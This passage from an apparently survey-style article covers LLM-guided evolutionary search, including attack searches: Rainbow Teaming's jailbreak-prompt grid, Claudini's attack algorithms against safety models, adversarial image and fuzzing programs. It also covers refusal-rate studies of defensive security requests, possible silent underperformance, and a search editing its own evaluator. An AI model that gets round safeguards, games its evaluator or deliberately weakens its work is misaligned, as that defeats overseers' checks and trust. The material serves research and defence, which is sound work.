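In a separate experiment, GPT-4 both wrote and judged poems on a grid of five genres and five tones. Each poem could score up to 10, so the maximum QD score across the 25 cells was 250. QDAIF scored 130, compared with 76 for 200 poems written without guidance. Much of this difference came from naming a genre and tone in the prompt. When the prompt named a random pair, poems written from scratch did about as well as evolved ones with the same guidance. QDAIF's lead over unguided writing grew when GPT-3.5 wrote the poems and GPT-4 judged them, so it did not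 depend on using the same model for both. The human study did not include the poems.

People still have to name the axes, and a poor choice can distort the results. When one axis ran from heroic spy to heroic politician, many stories focused on the hero rather than on what happened between the two characters.

### Searching for artificial life

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses separate components to propose and judge candidates. Its system, ASAL, searches for settings of simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. The judge is usually CLIP, a model that compares images with captions.

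Given a caption as the target, ASAL searches for a simulation whose picture matches it. In the single-caption tests, the proposer was a version of CMA-ES, the classical optimizer from the hyperparameter comparison. It receives only scores, so a new caption redirects the search without any other change, which comes close to meeting the strict retargeting test. Kumar and colleagues often traced failures to simulations that could not produce the requested pattern, a limit similar to the one a skeleton imposes. For example, "a caterpillar" appeared in a simulation of interacting particles only when there were at least 1,000 particles.

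ASAL can also look for simulations that keep producing something new. If $z_t$ is CLIP's embedding of the picture at time $t$, the search minimizes the average over time of

$$\max_{t'<t}\langle z_t,z_{t'}\rangle,$$

the similarity between each picture and the most similar earlier one. A simulation that freezes or repeats itself scores badly. The choice of embedding matters because random static never repeats pixel for pixel, although it always looks much the same to a person.

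Kumar and colleagues computed this score for all 262,144 rules in a family that includes Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. Because they scored every rule rather than searching for good ones, the result tests only the judge. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is encouraging, but that top 5% contains about 13,000 rules.

A third version searches for a set of simulations that differ as much as possible from one another. It found unfamiliar cell-like patterns in Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life. Collections chosen with CLIP looked slightly more varied than those chosen with DINOv2, a model trained only on images, and both looked much better than collections chosen by comparing pixels. The researchers compared the collections by eye and report no ratings from independent viewers for this comparison.

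They did not try the search for endless novelty in Lenia because early trials suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses that problem by using vision-language models to guide a search through Lenia for patterns that keep changing in new ways.

### When the judge shares the proposer's preferences

If the proposer and the judge are similar language models, the judge may reward what the proposer already tends to write. The formula for a simple archive shows why this is worse than an ordinary habit. Suppose the judge's score is

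$$s(x)=u(x)+c\ln p(x),$$

where $u(x)$ is the score a person would give, $p(x)$ is the probability that the proposer writes $x$, and $c$ measures how strongly the judge favours familiar work. The share of parents of kind $x$ is then proportional to

$$p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}=\exp\!\left(\frac{u(x)+(c+T)\ln p(x)}{T}\right).$$

The habit now affects the search twice, through the proposer and through the judge. If one kind of text is 99 times as common as another, a person has to rate the rarer kind $4.6\,(c+T)$ higher for it to supply as many parents. With $T=0.1$, that gap is 0.46 for an impartial judge ($c=0$) and 1.38 for a judge with $c=0.2$. Stricter selection lowers $T$ and shrinks the proposer's part, but with $c=0.2$ a gap of 0.92 would remain even at $T=0$. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem either, because the judge would still favor the common kind when both were available.

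None of these experiments measured $c$. It could be measured by collecting pairs of texts that people rate equally, one typical of the proposer and one unusual for it, and checking which the judge scores higher. Using another company's model as the judge helps only if the two models have different tendencies, and models from different companies share many. A judge of novelty does discourage repetition, but only when it identifies two texts as versions of the same thing.

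Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to fail once a system optimizes against it, and suggest updating it with fresh human ratings. The same caution applies when a user rewords the judge's prompt, because the new prompt is effectively a new evaluator. For example, evidence that people agree with a model's judgments of romance and horror does not show that they would agree with its judgments of suspense.

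### Novelty as a help towards an ordinary goal

A search with a fixed goal can use novelty to avoid evaluating near-duplicate programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) uses an embedding model to compare the editable part of each new program with the other programs on its island. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the difference is meaningful. If it isn't, the program is not evaluated.

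Lange and colleagues tested the filter's parts and found that comparing embeddings helped substantially, while the language-model judge added only a little. This suggests starting with the embedding comparison alone. Independent sampling, which uses no such filter, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on several problems, so the test doesn't show that a search needs one to do well.

The direct saving depends on the cost of evaluation. If a proposal costs $g$ to generate and $e$ to evaluate, and the filter removes a share $r$ of proposals that would all have failed, the cost of a success falls from $(g+e)/p$ to

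$$\frac{g+(1-r)\,e}{p}.$$

If $g$ is 1 cent, $e$ is 18 cents and the filter removes a third of proposals, the average cost per proposal drops from 19 cents to 13. When evaluation is nearly free, the filter can help only by keeping the archive varied.

ShinkaEvolve compares code, whereas Lehman and Stanley compared behaviour. Two differently written programs that produce the same circle packing can therefore both pass the filter. A program that differs from its parent in one important number may look like a duplicate, and is then kept only if the language-model judge accepts it as new.

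Another setting in ShinkaEvolve makes programs with fewer offspring more likely to be chosen as parents. It multiplies a program's selection weight by $1/(1+N)$, where $N$ is the number of offspring the program already has. A program with no offspring is therefore ten times as likely to become a parent as an equally good one with nine.

Dai and colleagues point out that a novelty filter follows the same rule throughout a run, although the value of testing a program changes as the search improves. They added EvoAlloc, their system for saving evaluations, to ShinkaEvolve and kept the standard checks. Final scores were 8.7% to 12.0% higher for the same number of full evaluations, which suggests that some new programs are not worth testing.

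### How open-ended the search can be

Program search is sometimes called open-ended because code can, in principle, express any computation. Gideoni and colleagues argue that current systems are open-ended only within limits set by people, who choose the family of solutions, the knowledge in the prompt and the evaluation. In their work on the uncertainty inequality, changing the family of functions improved the bound far more than searching within the old family had.

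Restricting the family had the same effect on two other problems as on circle packing. On the second autocorrelation inequality, where higher is better, ShinkaEvolve and both simpler methods stopped at 0.867 or 0.868 with functions limited to ten steps, while AlphaEvolve reached 0.896. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, all three stopped at 0.3824, while the best known value is 0.3809.

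OMNI-EPIC gives its language model more freedom by having it write both the task and the code that rewards success. But people still chose the robot, the physics simulator and the wording of the judge's prompt. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits which tasks are possible, and suggest letting the model modify simulators or write its own.

That freedom is riskier when the problem is fixed. Gideoni and colleagues had to change the evaluator to enlarge the family of functions, so a search that enlarged the family itself would be editing its own evaluator. It could then make the problem easier instead of finding a better answer. A separate checker for the original problem would prevent this only if it could reliably check any function the search might submit. Numerical integration was not that reliable, since it gave wrong results for AlphaEvolve's irregular functions.

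## Aiming the search at finding attacks

Evolutionary program search can also be used to find attacks. The evaluator runs each proposal against a target, such as a compiler or another AI model, and gives higher scores to proposals that make the target perform worse.

Searching for attacks is a useful test of retargeting because the evaluator is often easy to swap, while the model that proposes programs may be harder to redirect. A classical optimizer can maximize $-f$ in the same way it maximizes $f$, but a safety-trained language model may decline the new task, write weaker proposals, or lack the knowledge to write good ones.

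### Reversing the goal in bin packing

FunSearch had earlier evolved rules that pack items into few bins. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) used FunSearch to find sets of items that Best-Fit, a standard rule, packs badly. Best-Fit puts each item into the fullest bin with room for it. Each set is scored by the average number of bins Best-Fit uses when the items arrive in random order, divided by the smallest number possible.

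They set up three other problems the same way. In each row of the table, a higher number means a worse failure, and the search results are the best of 30 trials.

| Problem | Earlier record | Local search | FunSearch | After human refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Knapsack | 2.0 | 1.93 | 646.92 | grows without limit |
| Nested clustering | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
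| Gasoline puzzle | 2.0 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |

Local search, which makes small random changes to a list of numbers, nearly matched FunSearch on bin packing but did much worse on the knapsack problem. Each of its trials lasted only three minutes, so longer trials might have narrowed the gaps.

The researchers simplified the bin-packing result to six items of size 1/6 and seven of size 1/7. These fit exactly into two bins, but in random order they almost always take three, which gives a ratio of about 1.499. The ratio approaches 1.5 in larger versions of the same pattern.

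The experiment comes close to the strict retargeting test. The researchers prompted the model for a better-scoring program without showing it the scoring function, so it had to learn the goal mainly from the programs it saw. But they also had to replace the seed program, because the programs now produce lists of items instead of packing rules. The task also gave a safety-trained model no reason to refuse, since it was only about packing bins.

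### Attack programs against AI models

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) was an early search for real attack programs, in this case ones that alter an image slightly so that a small image classifier mislabels it. For each candidate, GPT-3.5 wrote one function inside a fixed skeleton, and the search ran for 20 generations of 10 candidates. The score was the average size of the change to eight images after 8,000 queries to the classifier, with smaller changes scoring better.

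The attacks were tested on 1,000 images, and an attack counted as successful if the change to the image was smaller than 0.5. With 10,000 queries, the evolved program succeeded on 80.3% of images, compared with 65.5% for the best hand-designed attack tested. With 5,000 queries, it succeeded on 0.5%, compared with 26.2% for the best hand-designed attack.

The search had fitted the program to the query budget in its evaluator. The choice of score also mattered. At 5,000 queries, the evolved program's average change was already smaller than the older attack's (0.62 compared with 1.09), but its results varied so little that almost none fell below 0.5. An evaluator that counted successes at several budgets would have favoured a different program.

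Program search has since produced stronger attack algorithms against language models. *Claudini* (2026) reports that coding agents found algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, although genuinely new ideas were rare. Against one safety model, the new algorithms succeeded on up to 80% of held-out requests, compared with at most 50% for earlier algorithms.

### Finding bugs in software

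Fuzzing tests software by feeding it many generated inputs and watching for crashes. *FunFuzz* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) adapted FunSearch's islands to fuzz GCC and Clang, two widely used compilers. (Romera Paredes also led the work on FunSearch.) The proposals are C and C++ programs for the compiler to process.

Crashes are too rare for their number to be a useful score in a search. Three 24-hour runs on GCC's C compiler, at roughly 250,000 programs each, found 14 distinct failures, or about one per 54,000 programs. FunFuzz therefore rewards each program for every line of the compiler's code that it is the first on its island to reach. A separate check records the failures. In short trials, adding a reward for failed compilations reduced the number of lines reached in GCC's C compiler by 13%, but increased it for the other three compilers tested.

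| Method | Failures in GCC (C) | Failures in Clang (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzz4All (language model) | 5 | 14 |
| Kitten (mutates a curated collection of programs) | 9 | 26 |
| FunFuzz | 14 | 24 |
| FunFuzz, starting from Kitten's collection | 34 | 52 |

Good starting programs more than doubled the number of failures FunFuzz found, so human-supplied material mattered here, as in other searches. The evaluator mattered less in the short trials, where choosing parents by score instead of at random raised coverage by 1% to 10%. Across all its runs, FunFuzz found 119 distinct failures, 80 of which compiler developers had confirmed when the paper appeared.

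*ELFuzz* (Chen, Dolan-Gavitt and Lin, 2025) evolved programs that generate test inputs, starting from one that produces random text. Each round keeps the ten generators that together reach the most code, which may differ from the ten that reach the most individually. For example, one generator might reach lines 1 to 6 of a program, another lines 1 to 5, and a third only lines 7 and 8. The first two reach the most lines individually but cover six between them, while the first and third cover eight.

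In a 14-day test on cvc5, a program that solves logical formulas, ELFuzz's inputs led to the discovery of five previously unknown bugs, three of them exploitable. The result is partly due to AFL++, a conventional fuzzer that mutated those inputs throughout the test.

### Searching for a language model's failures

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) treats the search for a language model's failures as a quality-diversity problem. It uses a MAP-Elites grid that holds prompts instead of programs, with ten categories of risk on one axis and ten styles of attack on the other. One model rewrites a stored prompt to fit another cell, the target model answers it, and a judge compares the answer with the one produced by that cell's current prompt. The cell keeps the prompt that produced the less safe answer.

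Comparing answers avoids a problem with fixed scales, where nothing can replace a prompt that has the maximum score, so the search stops improving that cell.

After 2,000 iterations, GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against two models with weaker safety training. GPT-4's labels matched people's about 81% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with each other. But on a separate grid for cybersecurity, an automatic evaluator classified every prompt as successful, while human experts classified 80% to 94% that way.

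Success rate alone is also a poor goal. The system discards any new prompt that is too similar to its parent. Without this filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, which made them less useful for mapping a model's weaknesses.

Samvelyan and colleagues also used the method to find trivia questions that the target answers wrongly. They needed new axes, new rewriting instructions and a new judge for this.

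### How much refusal limits the search

These searches provide little evidence about refusal, because FunFuzz's proposer was a base model, which had not been trained to refuse, and the bin-packing task was harmless. Studies outside program search measure refusal better.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an American competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive or uselessly general answers as refusals. The rate ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

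If a model refused at random, a search could absorb such a rate. With $g$ as the cost of a call, $e$ as the cost of an evaluation, $p$ as the chance of success and $r$ as the share of calls refused, a success costs

$$\frac{g/(1-r)+e}{p}.$$

At $r=0.122$, the cost of generation rises by 14% and the cost of evaluation stays the same.

But refusals cluster among similar requests. Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten requests closest in meaning to each request in their data. The models had refused 32.7% of these neighbors when the original request was refused, and 12.3% when it was answered. An evolutionary search sends many similar prompts, because it builds them from the same few parents. A model might therefore answer nearly all of them or refuse nearly all of them, and if it refused, the search would stall.

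A weakened proposal is harder to detect than a refusal. *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David and Gervais, 2026) compared standard models with third-party versions altered to refuse less, using 30 small security tasks in an isolated sandbox. Neither version of Gemma 4 31B refused anything, but the standard version completed 0.7% of runs and the altered version completed 14.0%.

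The study's controls suggest an explanation other than silent underperformance. The altered Gemma also did better on ordinary coding tasks, so it may simply have been better at this kind of work. In two other model families, the standard version did slightly better than the altered one: Qwen2.5-Coder (5.3% against 2.0%) and Llama 3.1 (3.3% against 0%). The experiment therefore cannot show how much safety training weakens a model's proposals.

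Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two commercial models released in June 2026, would allow a cleaner comparison. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos for vetted defenders, so running the same defensive search with each would measure the effect of the safeguards directly. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* reports that flagged requests to Fable 5 go to a different model, Opus 4.8. The experimenter would therefore have to record which model wrote each program, because a search could otherwise switch models partway through unnoticed.

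### Whether neutral wording removes the problem

An evaluator needs an exact definition of failure, such as a crash or the number of bins used, and the prompt can describe the task in the same plain terms. ELFuzz's prompt, for example, accurately describes the code as a generator of random test inputs. In a legitimate search, this wording keeps routine testing from sounding like an attack.

Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 30.5% of requests containing attack vocabulary and 11.2% of the rest. But the two groups also differed in subject, and refusal rates ranged from zero for analysing logs to 43.8% for securing systems, so vocabulary may explain only part of the gap.

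The published rates imply that only about 5% of the requests contained attack vocabulary, and that nearly 90% of the refused requests contained none. Attack terms and statements of authorization together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a measure of each request's overall meaning predicted them well. Neutral wording would therefore not prevent most of these refusals.

Explaining that the work is authorized did not help either. Campbell and colleagues found that 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization were refused, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. In David and Gervais's study, the standard Gemma model had no successes in 50 runs on a subset of tasks when told that the task was authorized and defensive.

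In a program search, the prompt also contains earlier programs, which may reveal the purpose even if the instructions are worded neutrally. Neutral wording can help a model recognize a harmless task as harmless, but these studies do not show that it makes a safety-trained model work toward any goal, as a classical optimizer does.

### Turning attacks into defences

The owner of a target can use the attacks the search finds to repair it. Samvelyan and colleagues collected 1,500 prompts that Rainbow Teaming had found against Llama 2 7B, trained the model to answer 1,200 of them safely, and tested it on the other 300. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, with almost no loss on tests of general ability.

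They then reran the whole search against the retrained model, and 39% of the prompts succeeded. The retraining had clearly helped, but results on the held-out prompts greatly overstated the improvement because those prompts came from searches against the old model. A defence needs testing against attacks designed for it. *Claudini* similarly argues that automated attack research should be the minimum standard for evaluating defences.

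Failures can also guide a search for better programs. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) describes experiments on a Microsoft method for routing network traffic. When the prompt included inputs on which the method did badly, and how badly, FunSearch found methods with a better worst case than before. The researchers generated those inputs only for the original method and reused them, so the new methods may have new weaknesses that the tests missed.

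### Who benefits, and where safeguards can sit

People who worry about the net effect point to how quickly a model can write an exploit. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own testing, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write one for a publicly known Windows flaw. Many organizations take much longer to install a fix. A defender also has to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works.

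The opposing view is that defenders gain more, because they have the source code, can test before release and can repair what they find. Campbell and colleagues add that model refusals hinder defenders most, since attackers can use models without restrictions. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use methods like theirs, but judge that the benefit of more reliable compilers outweighs the risk.

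None of these studies measures whether the search helps attackers or defenders more overall. The published cases mostly favour defence, but attackers have little reason to publish theirs. The balance probably depends largely on how quickly the owner of a target can fix it. The developer of a hosted model can retrain it and search again, while a flaw in widely installed software stays useful to attackers until users update.

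OpenAI trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests and monitors automatically for suspicious activity, and it acknowledges that both safeguards may affect legitimate security work. Access rules can reduce that effect by taking account of who is asking. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access, with stricter identity checks for the more permissive ones. The most permissive level provides GPT-5.5-Cyber, which differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in which requests it refuses, not in its ability.

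Companies have disagreed about how widely to offer such access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to about 40 organizations because it considered the model too dangerous for wide release, while OpenAI was expanding its programme for verified defenders.

The evaluator is another place for controls, because it determines which systems the search can reach. David and Gervais argue for enforcing policy across the whole system, where an operator can see permissions, actions and evidence together. Their test environment has no internet access by default and logs every action. An organization could likewise limit its evaluator to copies of software it owns.

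A company that hosts only the proposer sees less. Google, for example, receives the programs and scores from an AlphaEvolve search but cannot see what happens in the customer's evaluator. A hosting company's monitors and access rules do not cover someone who runs both an open model and the evaluator locally, as the ELFuzz researchers did.
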